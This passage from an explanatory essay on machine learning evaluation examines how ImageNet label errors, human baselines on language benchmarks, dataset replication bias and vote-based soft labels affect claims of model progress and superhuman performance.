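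Voting doesn't help when people are answering a different question from the one that produced the label. When Tsipras and colleagues had annotators pick each picture's main object, the group's choice matched the recorded label on only about 80% of the images, even though that label was among the options. Vasudevan and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% for ViT-3B, but this doesn't show that the model recognises objects better than people, because it was trained to predict the recorded label, while the annotators were picking the main object.

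### Human scores on language benchmarks

Similar problems affect comparisons on text. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores for two benchmarks of language understanding, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and the human score had fallen to eighth place in the overall ranking. The best systems also beat people on both versions of SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension.

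For the first version of SQuAD, the human score came from comparing one person's answer with the answers of others, as in the first row of the table above. The best system beat that score by 8.3 points. For the second version, the human prediction was the majority answer from several people, and the best system's lead was 4.1 points. The smaller lead is consistent with the 60/40 example, but the two versions also differ in other ways. For instance, the second includes questions that have no answer.

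On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 questions, while systems answered the whole test set. On BoolQ, those 100 questions were about 3% of the test set. People scored 89.0%, and the best of the top five systems scored 92.4%. The human score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this result doesn't establish that the system was better.

The people may also have had little reason to try hard. Workers on one of the tasks earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and workers on SQuAD were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. On MultiRC, where each answer is either right or wrong, human error was 18.2%, and the workers' pay is unknown.

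Some of the recorded answers are also wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage calls shower gel an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the recorded answer is "true", so a careful reader who answers "false" is marked wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues note that a system can sometimes give the recorded answer without good evidence for it, by finding accidental patterns that connect the training and test questions. People who see only a few practice questions can't do this.

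The word "superhuman" still often means little more than a score above the human average, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for testing models on chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

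### How a model trained on human answers can beat people

In the 60/40 example, the model only looks better than people, but a model trained on human answers can also actually be better. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways this could happen.

The simplest reason a model can be more accurate than the people whose answers it predicts is that averaging reduces noise. Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, and two people guess 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. A model that predicts their average, 105, has a squared error of only 25.

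A model can also combine the knowledge of many specialists. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will answer a question about insects like an entomologist and a question about water like a hydrologist. This probably helps explain why the models are good at identifying dogs. Shankar and colleagues consider ImageNet's dog labels good because many come from the descriptions that owners gave their photographs. A model trained on these labels learns from the owners of every breed, and hardly anyone knows every breed as well as its owners do.

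A model that combines what different people know can even answer a question that none of them could. In a simplified version of Cunningham's example, three items cost 10 in total. One person knows that the total without the second item is 7, and another knows that the total without the third is 8. Neither person alone can work out the price of the first item. A model that has learned from both can infer that the second item costs 3 and the third costs 2, which leaves 5 for the first.

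The fourth mechanism is that a model may start with better assumptions about what patterns to expect. Cunningham imagines a model that trains on astronomers' records and picks up a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If we ask the model where Venus will be, it may give the answer an astronomer would give, but it may use the cycle and do better if we ask it to complete a record of where Venus was observed.

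Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without being able to state it. Many people can recognise a persuasive text but couldn't write one. A model that has learned to predict their judgements can search for a text they would rate highly.

### Four meanings of superhuman

How impressive these advantages are depends on which people the model beats. Cunningham distinguishes four standards. A model may have a smaller error than:

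- people have on average;
- the average of everyone's answers;
- the best single person;
- the best person on each separate question.

A model can beat the average annotator just by being consistent. In the 60/40 example, it also beats every individual annotator, because they are all equally inconsistent. But it can only tie with a large crowd's vote, and it can't beat the best human answer on each image, because someone always gives the recorded label.

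Cunningham's main worry is that a benchmark can't show a model overtaking all of us when human labels define the right answer, because the score falls whenever the model is right and the labels are wrong. Suppose people mislabel 1,000 of 50,000 images, all in the same way. One model repeats these mistakes and gets another 500 images wrong. It scores 99%, although it is right about only 97% of the images. A second model identifies every image correctly but scores 98%, so the benchmark ranks it below the first.

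To detect such a model, we need correct labels that don't come from people looking at the test images. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of things we have already identified, or blurring existing photographs whose contents we know. If a model still recognises the dog in a picture too blurred for any person to recognise it, the model is better than people at that task. In 2023 he found little clear evidence that models trained on human answers had surpassed people in this strongest sense, but he noted that most benchmarks couldn't have shown it.

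For some tasks, there is no correct answer independent of human judgment. Cunningham gives the example of a sentence's meaning, which depends on how people understand it.

### When consistency is a real advantage

One could object that the 60/40 example treats the model's consistency as a trick, when consistency is often what we want. If 60% of doctors recognise a disease on a scan and 40% miss it, a model that always gives the majority's answer is right every time. A patient would do better with that model than with a randomly chosen doctor, even if the model detects nothing that the doctors can't. A group of doctors could do equally well by voting, but the model would be cheaper and faster.

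This is right when the minority is mistaken. It doesn't apply to the desk photograph, where both "desk" and "monitor" are correct, so someone who always says "monitor" knows no more than people who say "desk". And when most people are mistaken, as with the pet ferrets, a model that always gives the majority's answer is wrong each time.

All three cases can produce the same vote and the same score. To tell them apart, we have to check the images people disagreed on against another source, such as a biopsy or a zoologist. We can then count how often the more common answer is right, how often it is wrong and how often both answers are valid. Only the first kind of image supports a claim that the model is better than a person.

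### When people can't tell the model from the label

We could also avoid recorded labels by asking people to judge each model's answers directly. Tsipras and colleagues tried this in 2020 with non-expert annotators. The annotators were almost as likely to accept the best models' predictions as they were to accept the recorded labels, both when asked whether the picture contained the object and when asked to pick the main object. They often accepted predictions that differed from the recorded label.

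The models were clearly good by then, and the better ones made fewer mistakes that annotators rejected. But the result also shows the judges' limits. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures of two similar terrier breeds, and non-experts accept either name for 90% of them. A model that identifies 600 dogs correctly and one that identifies 950 would both get about 900 approvals. The non-experts would notice if a model called the dogs cats, but they couldn't tell which of these two models was better at distinguishing the breeds.

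Tsipras and colleagues concluded that a crowd may no longer be able to tell whether a further gain in accuracy reflects better recognition or a closer fit to ImageNet's peculiarities. A model could get better at identifying terriers without the crowd approving any more of its labels. Before relying on a crowd, researchers can show it pictures whose correct labels they know from another source and check how often it prefers the right label to a similar wrong one.

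Vasudevan and colleagues used a trained panel because non-experts struggle to assess the mistakes that models still make. Even on the panel, one member sometimes found evidence that all the others had missed, so they discussed every disagreement before the final vote. For example, a model had labelled a yellow car a taxi, although only its colour suggested this. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched for pictures of taxis there. The car model and licence plate design matched, so the label was correct.

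## Testing whether late gains on a benchmark are real progress

Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 88% in 2020 to 91% in 2022. By then, non-expert judges could no longer tell the best models apart. Suppose a new model gains one percentage point by matching 500 more recorded labels. In some of these pictures, it may have identified an object that older models got wrong. Others may be like the desk photograph, where an older model answered "desk" and the new one answers "monitor".

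To find out how much of a gain comes from better recognition, researchers can rescore the models on better labels, examine the remaining errors, check whether the models keep their ranking, or test them on new data.

### Scoring the models again on better labels

Beyer and colleagues sorted their models by top-1 accuracy, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, and fitted a line to each. Among the weaker models, each extra point of top-1 accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy, which accepts any label that their annotators judged valid. Among the stronger models it came with only 0.51 points. Two pairs of models show the same pattern:

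| Model | Top-1 accuracy | ReaL accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 71.56% | 79.01% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24% | 84.79% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |

From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, ReaL accuracy rose 0.87 points for each point of top-1 accuracy. From NASNet-A Large to Noisy Student it rose 0.52.

A slope of 0.51 is still progress, since it means about 240 more correct answers on the 46,837 images with ReaL labels for every 500 extra matches with the recorded labels. Progress also looks steadier if we count the share of errors removed. ResNet-152 made 28% fewer ReaL errors than VGG-16, and Noisy Student made 24% fewer than NASNet-A Large. Top-1 errors fell by 23% in the first comparison and 33% in the second. So real improvement slowed only a little, but top-1 accuracy understated it in the first comparison and overstated it in the second.

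We also can't work out from the slope what share of the new matches reflects better recognition. Suppose a model gains 500 matches over an older one. In 300 of these pictures it identifies an object that the older model got wrong, in 150 it switches from one valid label to another, and in 50 it switches from a correct answer to a wrong recorded label. Its ReaL accuracy rises by 250 images, or 0.53 points, although 60% of the new matches come from better recognition. Beyer and colleagues compared models with a random choice among the valid labels and found that the models had learned labelling habits. They think these habits may explain why the gains carry over only in part.

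The recorded labels, scored as if they were a model's answers, got 90.02% ReaL accuracy. The Google models Noisy Student and BiT-L both scored about 90.5%, and a combination of the three best models scored 91.20%. By this measure, these models' answers described the pictures more accurately than the recorded labels did.

A model that matched every recorded label would score 100% on top-1 accuracy and 90.02% on ReaL. Noisy Student scored 11.6 points lower on top-1 accuracy but half a point higher on ReaL. Raising its top-1 accuracy to 100% would therefore slightly lower its ReaL score. A model can still improve on both measures for a while, but as its top-1 accuracy nears 100%, its ReaL score has to level off and eventually fall.

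The half-point lead is only about 250 images. BiT-L also had some advantage because it was one of the six models used to propose candidate labels for ReaL, although Noisy Student did equally well without being one of them.

The newer labels from Kisel and colleagues (2026) allow a rough repeat of the test with later models. From EfficientNetV2 to EVA-02, accuracy rose from 85.28% to 90.13% on the recorded labels and from 86.53% to 90.04% on the new ones. Each point gained on the recorded labels therefore came with a gain of 0.72 points on the new labels, or 0.58 for the last step alone, from EfficientNet-L2 to EVA-02. More than half of the gain thus also appeared on the new labels, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The team's scoring also accepts synonyms under both sets of labels, which removes one source of gains that don't reflect real progress.

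### Reading the remaining errors

Even with better labels, a score counts every error equally, whether a model confuses two terriers or labels dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore had their panel of five review every remaining mistake that two top models made on the 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had listed the valid labels.

The panel first reviewed ViT-3B, which had 89.5% top-1 accuracy and 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 cases, nobody had judged the model's answer before because no earlier model had given it. The panel judged 140 of these answers correct. After reviewing the rest, it classed 298 of the 676 (44%) as correct answers, unclear cases or images with a faulty label. This raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

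So even a list of several valid labels goes out of date as models improve.

The panel sorted the 378 real mistakes by cause:

- 64% confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.
- 14% gave the nearest class to something that has no class of its own, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla.
- 14% seemed to rely on the surroundings, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer.
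- 8% involved an unusual example of its class.

It called 41% of them major, meaning that anyone who understands the classes would find the answer obviously wrong.

The second model, Greedy Soups, had 90.9% top-1 accuracy and, after the same review, 98.6% multi-label accuracy. It gained 1.4 points over the first model in top-1 accuracy and 0.7 points on the reviewed labels, a ratio of 0.5, which is close to the slope of 0.51 for the stronger models of 2020. Major mistakes fell from about 155 to about 90, and minor ones from about 225 to 160. The panel found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first.

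The totals also show only the net improvement. Before the panel reviewed its new answers, Greedy Soups had corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but made 170 mistakes on images that ViT-3B got right.

Vasudevan and colleagues then collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake, and called the set ImageNet-M. CoCa, a model with 91.0% top-1 accuracy after training on ImageNet, got 42 right, while most models from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25. This suggests the newest models were fixing some obvious errors. But 42 out of 68 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the team warns against ranking models on such a small set.

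The panel reviewed only the answers that the answer key marked wrong, so it could correct unfair penalties but couldn't detect cases where a model got credit for repeating a label error.

### Sorting the errors of 962 models

Reading errors by hand is slow, and two models can't show a trend. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts errors into roughly the panel's categories. For each answer that differs from the recorded label, the program goes through these steps and stops at the first that fits:

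1. The answer means the same as the recorded label or includes it. "Tusker", for instance, is acceptable for an African elephant.
2. The answer is on the image's list of valid labels.
3. The answer and a valid label belong to the same group of similar classes, such as cornet and French horn. The team defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. The picture seems to show something similar to the answer that has no ImageNet class. To test this, the program finds the ten most similar training images and checks whether any belongs to the answer's group. If so, it has CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, choose among names from inside and outside ImageNet.
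5. The image is one that Vasudevan's panel had marked as an unusual example.
6. The answer and a valid label often appear together in other pictures, as skis and ski masks do.

Answers that stop at the first two steps are not errors. The team treats an error that fits none of the steps as an unexplained failure, the most severe kind.

Peychev and colleagues ran the program on 962 models and found that the share of errors left unexplained falls as top-1 accuracy rises. Unexplained failures therefore fall faster than total errors. For example, if one model gets 10% of images wrong and half of its errors are unexplained, while a better model gets 5% wrong and a quarter are unexplained, total errors halve but unexplained failures fall by three quarters, from 5% of images to 1.25%.

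For man-made objects, the share of severe errors fell about three times as fast once models passed roughly 80% top-1 accuracy. This is the best evidence I know of that late gains on ImageNet are real. If strong models improved only by guessing which valid label the dataset's makers had recorded, nothing would make their severe errors fall faster.

Some answers in the same data count as wrong only because the recorded label leaves out the valid object they name. As accuracy rises, the number of these answers first grows, because better models name more real objects. It then shrinks, which Peychev and colleagues attribute to models learning which of the objects ImageNet records. Late gains include both better recognition and better prediction of ImageNet's labels.

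The program mostly agrees with the panel about the type of mistake, but it counts far fewer mistakes as severe. For the 316 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes that it could explain, it chose the same category as the panel 73% of the time, and where they differed, the team thought the panel clearly right in only 32 cases. It left the other 62 mistakes (16%) unexplained, which it treats as severe, whereas the panel called 41% of the 378 major. The program counts "desktop computer" for a desk without a computer as explained, though a person may find it obviously wrong. The share of errors without a recognisable cause has therefore fallen, but that share excludes many obvious errors.

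The categories also come from studying very strong models, so some errors of weaker models may look unexplained because nobody has looked for their causes. I suspect this effect is small, because only the fifth step depends directly on which images the strong models missed, and it covers at most about 2% of errors.

The trend doesn't contradict the panel's finding for two models. The share of mistakes judged major was 40.7% for ViT-3B and 35.7% for Greedy Soups. With so few mistakes, that difference has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so a gradual decline would be easy to miss. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues also asked people to judge models' apparent mistakes and found fewer clear ones among the more accurate models.

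### Do the models keep their order?

Many people use a benchmark only to choose between models. For these users, label errors matter if they change which model scores highest.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten test sets for label errors. Their method, confident learning, uses only the recorded labels and a model's probabilities for images it was not trained on. It estimates how often images of each class are labeled as another class, and uses this to estimate the total number of errors. It then flags that many images, starting with those where the model's probability for the recorded label is furthest below its probability for another class.

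For ImageNet, the team used a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 images. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each image showed the recorded label, the model's predicted label, both or neither. In 2,916 cases, fewer than three workers chose the recorded label alone, and the team counted these as errors. In 1,428 of these cases, a majority chose the model's predicted label.

When Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors and ranked 34 models again, the order hardly changed. But on just the 1,428 images with corrected labels, the order nearly reversed. NASNet-A Large ranked first on the original labels for these images and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

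The overall score is an average over correctly labelled and mislabelled images, weighted by the size of each group, so the mislabelled images are too few to change the models' ranking unless their share grows. Northcutt and colleagues simulated this growth by removing correctly labelled images at random. On corrected labels, ResNet-50 beat ResNet-18 at the actual rate of 2.9% mislabelled images, but ResNet-18 overtook it at 9%. That increase, which they describe as small, triples the share of mislabelled images and required discarding about two thirds of the correctly labelled ones.

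The reversal also comes partly from how they found the errors. An image joined the group of 1,428 only if a ResNet-50 predicted a class other than its label and workers accepted that prediction. The ResNet-50 is therefore right about these images by construction, and a smaller network of the same family probably shares many of its answers. If NASNet-A Large predicted the correct class for a mislabeled image but the ResNet-50 predicted the wrong label, the image never entered the group.

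Most of the errors are in images that weren't flagged. Experts checked a sample of these and judged 16% mislabelled, which brings the estimate for the whole validation set close to 20%. In about half of the mislabelled images, both labels apply. Without those images, the rate is about 9%, not far from the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found later.

The labels of Kisel and colleagues (2026) give a fairer test, because their annotators went through every image in 625 classes. Thirteen models kept most of their places. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stayed first and second, and the last six also kept their order. The changes were in the middle:

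| Model | Recorded labels | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.28% | 86.53% |
| DINOv3, using ImageNet's training labels | 84.18% | 85.61% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.14% | 87.12% |
| SigLIP 2 (smaller version) | 83.30% | 86.83% |
| SigLIP | 82.40% | 86.45% |

EfficientNetV2 led the largest SigLIP 2 by about 360 images on the recorded labels and trailed it by about 180 on the new ones. Both models trained on ImageNet's labels scored lower on the new labels, relative to the three that were not. Not every change in rank is meaningful, though. EfficientNetV2's remaining lead over the original SigLIP is 25 images out of 31,250.

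On the 1,894 images where the annotators had replaced the recorded label with a single new one, the order again nearly reversed. InternVL3.5, a multimodal language model that ranks 11th overall, came first with 39.0%, about 230 images ahead of EVA-02, which came 12th with 26.8%. On the 16,177 images whose only valid label is the recorded one, EVA-02 was ahead of InternVL3.5 by about 4,100 images.

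This is why label errors rarely change which model ranks first. They can when two models have close scores and only one of them learned from the benchmark's own labels, which is common late in a benchmark's life.

Many images don't affect how models rank. In *Trivial or Impossible* (2022), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared 11 very different models and found that practically all of them got the same 46.0% of the validation images right and the same 11.5% wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could separate one model from another. Known label errors explained little of this pattern, so correcting the labels would not remove it.

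### New photographs from the same procedure

None of the checks so far can rule out that models have adapted to these 50,000 validation images. For years, researchers have chosen model designs and settings by their validation scores, and a choice that helps only on those images would look like progress.

When Recht and colleagues collected the 10,000 new images of ImageNetV2, they reasoned that such overfitting should be worst for the newest models, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Gains on the old images should then shrink on the new ones. Instead they grew slightly. The accuracies of their models closely follow a line:

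new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

PNASNet, the best model on the original images, scored 82.9% on them and 72.2% on the new ones. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% and 67.0%. PNASNet's lead over ResNet-152 was 4.6 points on the original images and 5.2 on the new ones. The models' ranking also hardly changed, as PNASNet fell from first to third and AlexNet stayed 64th.

A slope above 1 overstates the progress on the new images, because models start with more errors there. PNASNet makes 61% fewer errors than AlexNet on the original images and 50% fewer on the new ones. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of tuning produced no real progress.

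Every model still lost 11 to 14 points on the new images, and much of that loss came from how the team matched them to the original ones. The team measured each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that the image shows its class, and then chose new images with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the originals.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses coins to explain the flaw. In its example, one pile holds coins that always land heads, and another, large pile holds fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

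The candidate photographs from Flickr were worse on average than ImageNet's, which had already passed a filter. With only about ten annotators per image, a candidate's high score was more likely to be due to chance. In a simple version of Engstrom and colleagues' model, matching with ten annotators produces a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates.

They tested this by asking 40 new annotators about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht's team had measured a slightly higher frequency for the new ones. They also rebuilt the new set from the old votes, using five annotators per image instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the theory predicts.

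After correcting for the bias, they estimate that 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remain unexplained. That remainder could be due to overfitting to the old images or some harmless difference between the two sets, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Images with several valid labels may explain another part of the drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, compared 315 models on both sets. By their count, 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original images. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on the new images. When any valid label was accepted as correct, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was below one point.

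I doubt that the two sets differ this much. The 16% comes from ReaL, which kept a single label for the half of the images that nobody checked, while ImageNetV2 was labelled separately. When Shankar and colleagues had the same people review 1,000 images from each set, they found several labels in 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. Accepting more labels on one set raises its score, so part of the shrinkage probably comes from the difference in labelling. With the same reviewers for both sets, most models still lost 5 to 8 points.

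Recht's team built ImageNetV2 by copying ImageNet's procedure, so the new set can reveal whether models overfit to the original test images, but not whether they overfit to the procedure used to label those images.

### Other datasets

To see whether gains on ImageNet help elsewhere, we need images collected in another way. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained 19 models, with top-1 accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six practical tasks, tuning the settings for every model. For models above 70%, the table shows how much better they did on each task for every ten extra points on ImageNet. The tasks use different measures, all scaled from 0 to 100.

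| Task | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
| --- | --- |
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, progress on ImageNet brought almost no gain. Even the two larger gains are uncertain, because individual models scatter widely around the trend.

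A better ImageNet model may fail to improve on another task because that task is already solved. On handwritten digits, for example, even a mediocre ImageNet model reaches 99%. To account for this, Fang and colleagues chose four of their tasks from public competitions, where the winning entries show what scores are possible. On the eye images, the winner scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. With larger images, extra data and more varied training pictures, Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. ResNet-152 is the better ImageNet model, but it scored no higher on this task, even though the winning score shows there was room to improve.

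An earlier study led by Kornblith found that better ImageNet models consistently did better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues looked into the origins of those datasets and showed that all 12 consisted of pictures from the web, often collected by keyword search. ImageNet gains seem to carry over best to datasets made the way ImageNet was. That could be because the photographs are alike or because the labels have similar quirks, but we can't tell which from these results.

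A gain on ImageNet can be real despite a poor result on cassava leaves, because a model can get better at telling terriers apart without getting better at identifying plant diseases. The best model in the comparison had 83.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment provides little evidence about gains above that level. Fang's team did test one stronger model on the camera-trap images, a version of CLIP with 85.4% on ImageNet, and it did better than the others.

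A different task can change which model looks best, even with ImageNet's own classes. Anzaku and colleagues pasted two to nine cut-out objects onto a black background and checked whether a model's top answers named all of them. The best model on this task ranked 14th of the 315 models on top-1 accuracy, and the third-best ranked 56th.

### When the checks disagree

Because each check is blind to something, a gain can pass one and fail another. Here is what we should expect if a model's extra matches all come from a single source:

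| Source of the extra matches | Accuracy on better labels | Accuracy on new images from the same procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising more objects | Rises | Rises |
| Predicting which valid label the makers recorded | Stays the same | Rises |
| Repeating systematic label errors | Stays the same or falls | Rises if the errors recur |
| Memorising the validation labels | Rises, to 90.02% at most | Stays the same |

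The last row may be surprising, but most recorded labels are valid, so a model that had memorised all 50,000 would get 90.02% on ReaL, more than all but the very best models of 2020. Detecting memorisation therefore requires new photographs, while detecting a model that has learned the labelling procedure requires better labels. A gain on both tests is hard to explain without better recognition, although a mixture of memorising and learning the procedure could produce one.

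A real gain can also fail a check. If a model gets better at telling terriers apart but the annotators accept either name, the check won't show the improvement. We can't say whether an apparent gain like this is real until a dog expert has checked the labels.

The check that matters most depends on the claim. To show that a new model recognises more of what is in ImageNet's photographs, researchers need better labels, and new photographs to rule out memorising. To show that its mistakes have become less serious, they need to examine the mistakes themselves. To show that one model is better than another, they need a ranking that holds after the labels are corrected, with a lead larger than chance would produce. A hospital that wants to screen eyes should test the models on photographs of eyes, because for that task Fang's results give almost no reason to prefer the model with the higher ImageNet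 score.

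## Tasks where people's answers are the thing to predict

Many questions have no correct answer independent of what people say, so nobody can overrule the annotators. Identifying the species of a photographed snake is different, because the animal has one species whatever annotators call it, and a zoologist can correct their labels.

Whether a ring of dough is already a bagel depends on how people use the word "bagel". Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*. Contestants had searched a public image collection for pictures that models might label wrongly, such as borderline cases of "bird", "child" and "athlete". At least 19 raters in the United States, Canada and India then judged whether each of 10,668 labels applied to its image. For 38.5% of the labels, neither "yes" nor "no" received 66% of the votes. The contestants had chosen difficult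 images, so the share would be lower for ordinary photographs.

Other questions are about people's judgements. If 60% of people find a remark offensive and 40% don't, that split is the full answer.

| Question | What settles it | What a 60/40 vote means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which species is this snake? | The animal | At least 40% of the voters are wrong |
| Is this dough or a bagel? | How people use the words | Usage is divided |
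| Is this remark offensive? | The judgement of the people asked | Opinion is divided |

On a question of opinion, the label also depends on who votes. If a remark offends 70% of one group and 30% of another, the majority label will be "offensive" when most of the voters come from the first group and "not offensive" when most come from the second.

Some images have a correct label but don't show enough to determine it. The white cream in ReImageNet's beach photograph is either sunscreen or face paint, but the picture doesn't show which. The best answer is then a probability, which people's votes may estimate poorly. Even if 80% of people guess sunscreen, the cream might be sunscreen in only half of such photographs.

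### Fifty votes per picture

For questions of usage and opinion, a benchmark can keep all the votes as a soft label instead of only the winner. The best-known example for images is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, made from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They chose CIFAR-10 because its pictures are tiny, so people disagree about them. People rarely disagree about sharp pictures in classes that don't overlap, so measuring their disagreement would have taken far more votes.

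Each of 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk sorted 200 pictures, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten class names around the picture. The names' positions varied between people, so a habit of clicking in one place would not favour any class. Every 20 pictures, an obvious one served as an attention check, and the team excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. This left 511,400 judgements, between 47 and 63 per picture.

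### Scoring a model against the votes

Image classifiers give a probability for every class, and we can compare these probabilities with the shares of the votes. Peterson and colleagues did this with cross-entropy. For one picture, it is

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of people who chose the answer) × ln(model's probability for the answer)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A benchmark's score is the average over its pictures, and lower is better.

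If 60% of people label a picture A and 40% label it B, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of −(0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1) = 0.98. The table compares this model with three others.

| Model's probability for A | First answer matches the majority | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.85 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 |
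| 0.40 | No | 0.75 |

Top-1 accuracy scores the first three models the same, although only the third predicts the correct split of votes. The fourth scores zero, but its probabilities are closer to the votes than those of the first two.

The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.67 on this picture and 0 on a picture that everyone labels the same way. A benchmark with more pictures that people disagree about therefore has a higher minimum, so we have to subtract each benchmark's minimum before comparing cross-entropies between benchmarks.

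Scoring against votes also removes the reward for guessing how the makers chose a label. In the earlier example, the makers recorded A for 90% of the split images with a white background and 30% of those without one. A model that has learned this pattern gives A a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the background. Its average cross-entropy against the recorded labels is 0.47, better than the 0.67 of a model that always gives A a probability of 0.6. But if the voters ignore the background, the first model's cross-entropy against their votes is 0.92, while the second model's is still 0.67.

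Cross-entropy gives a model an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an answer that even one careless voter chose. It also scores errors of the same size differently. If 60% of voters chose A over B, predictions of 90% and 30% for A are both off by 30 points, but their cross-entropies are 0.98 and 0.87. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting disagreement whose organisers replaced cross-entropy for reasons like these. They now add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, which treats those two errors alike. For ratings on a scale, they use a measure that also counts how far apart the ratings are, so if everyone rates a remark 6 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting 5 is a smaller error than predicting 1.

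### Training on the votes

Peterson and colleagues also trained eight network designs on the votes and, for comparison, on the usual single labels for the same pictures. They tested both versions on other CIFAR-10 pictures and on sets of pictures increasingly unlike them. The most different set used loosely related ImageNet classes, such as zebras for "horse" and ibexes for "deer". The table shows averages over the eight designs, with cross-entropy measured against the single labels of the test pictures.

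| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, votes | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Loosely related ImageNet classes | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by only one or two points, but cross-entropy fell by about 30% to 40%. The networks trained on votes differed mainly in their confidence, which was much lower when they were wrong and only slightly lower when they were right.

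Networks learned about as much from a single label per picture, drawn at random from its votes, as from the full shares of votes. A VGG network's cross-entropy against people's votes was 0.35 after training on the random labels, 0.34 after training on the full shares and 0.54 after training on the usual labels. A training set therefore doesn't have to store every vote for a model to learn how people divide, because randomly chosen single votes, taken over many pictures, reveal the split that majority labels hide.

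CIFAR-10H is a good test of whether a model predicts people's answers, but a flawed test of whether it recognises animals, because a model that recognises a cat in a shrunken image gets a bad score if most voters mistook the cat for a dog.

### Disagreement that more votes don't remove

In language tasks, people often disagree even when they can read every word. In sentence inference, annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. One text in the LeWiDi competition is "yeah i can believe that", and the statement is "I agree with what you said." Two of the four annotators judged that the statement follows, and two chose neither. Both answers are defensible, because "i can believe that" can express agreement or mean only that something is believable.

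In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that many disagreements like this remained as they collected more ratings and gave raters more or less context. This suggests that those disagreements weren't careless mistakes, which more votes would have outweighed. In 2020, Yixin Nie and colleagues collected 100 votes for each of 4,645 examples from existing inference benchmarks. The models of the time were almost always right where people agreed, but barely beat random guessing where people were most divided. Those divided examples accounted for most of the models' common errors, so a gain in accuracy near the top of such a benchmark would have come largely from predicting narrow majorities.

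Vote counts alone don't show whether a minority label is a legitimate reading or a slip. For VariErr, one of the competition's datasets, four annotators labelled 500 examples and gave 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged in a second round whether each label and explanation was valid. A label is probably a mistake if even the annotator who gave it rejects it, and probably a legitimate reading if it survives this review.

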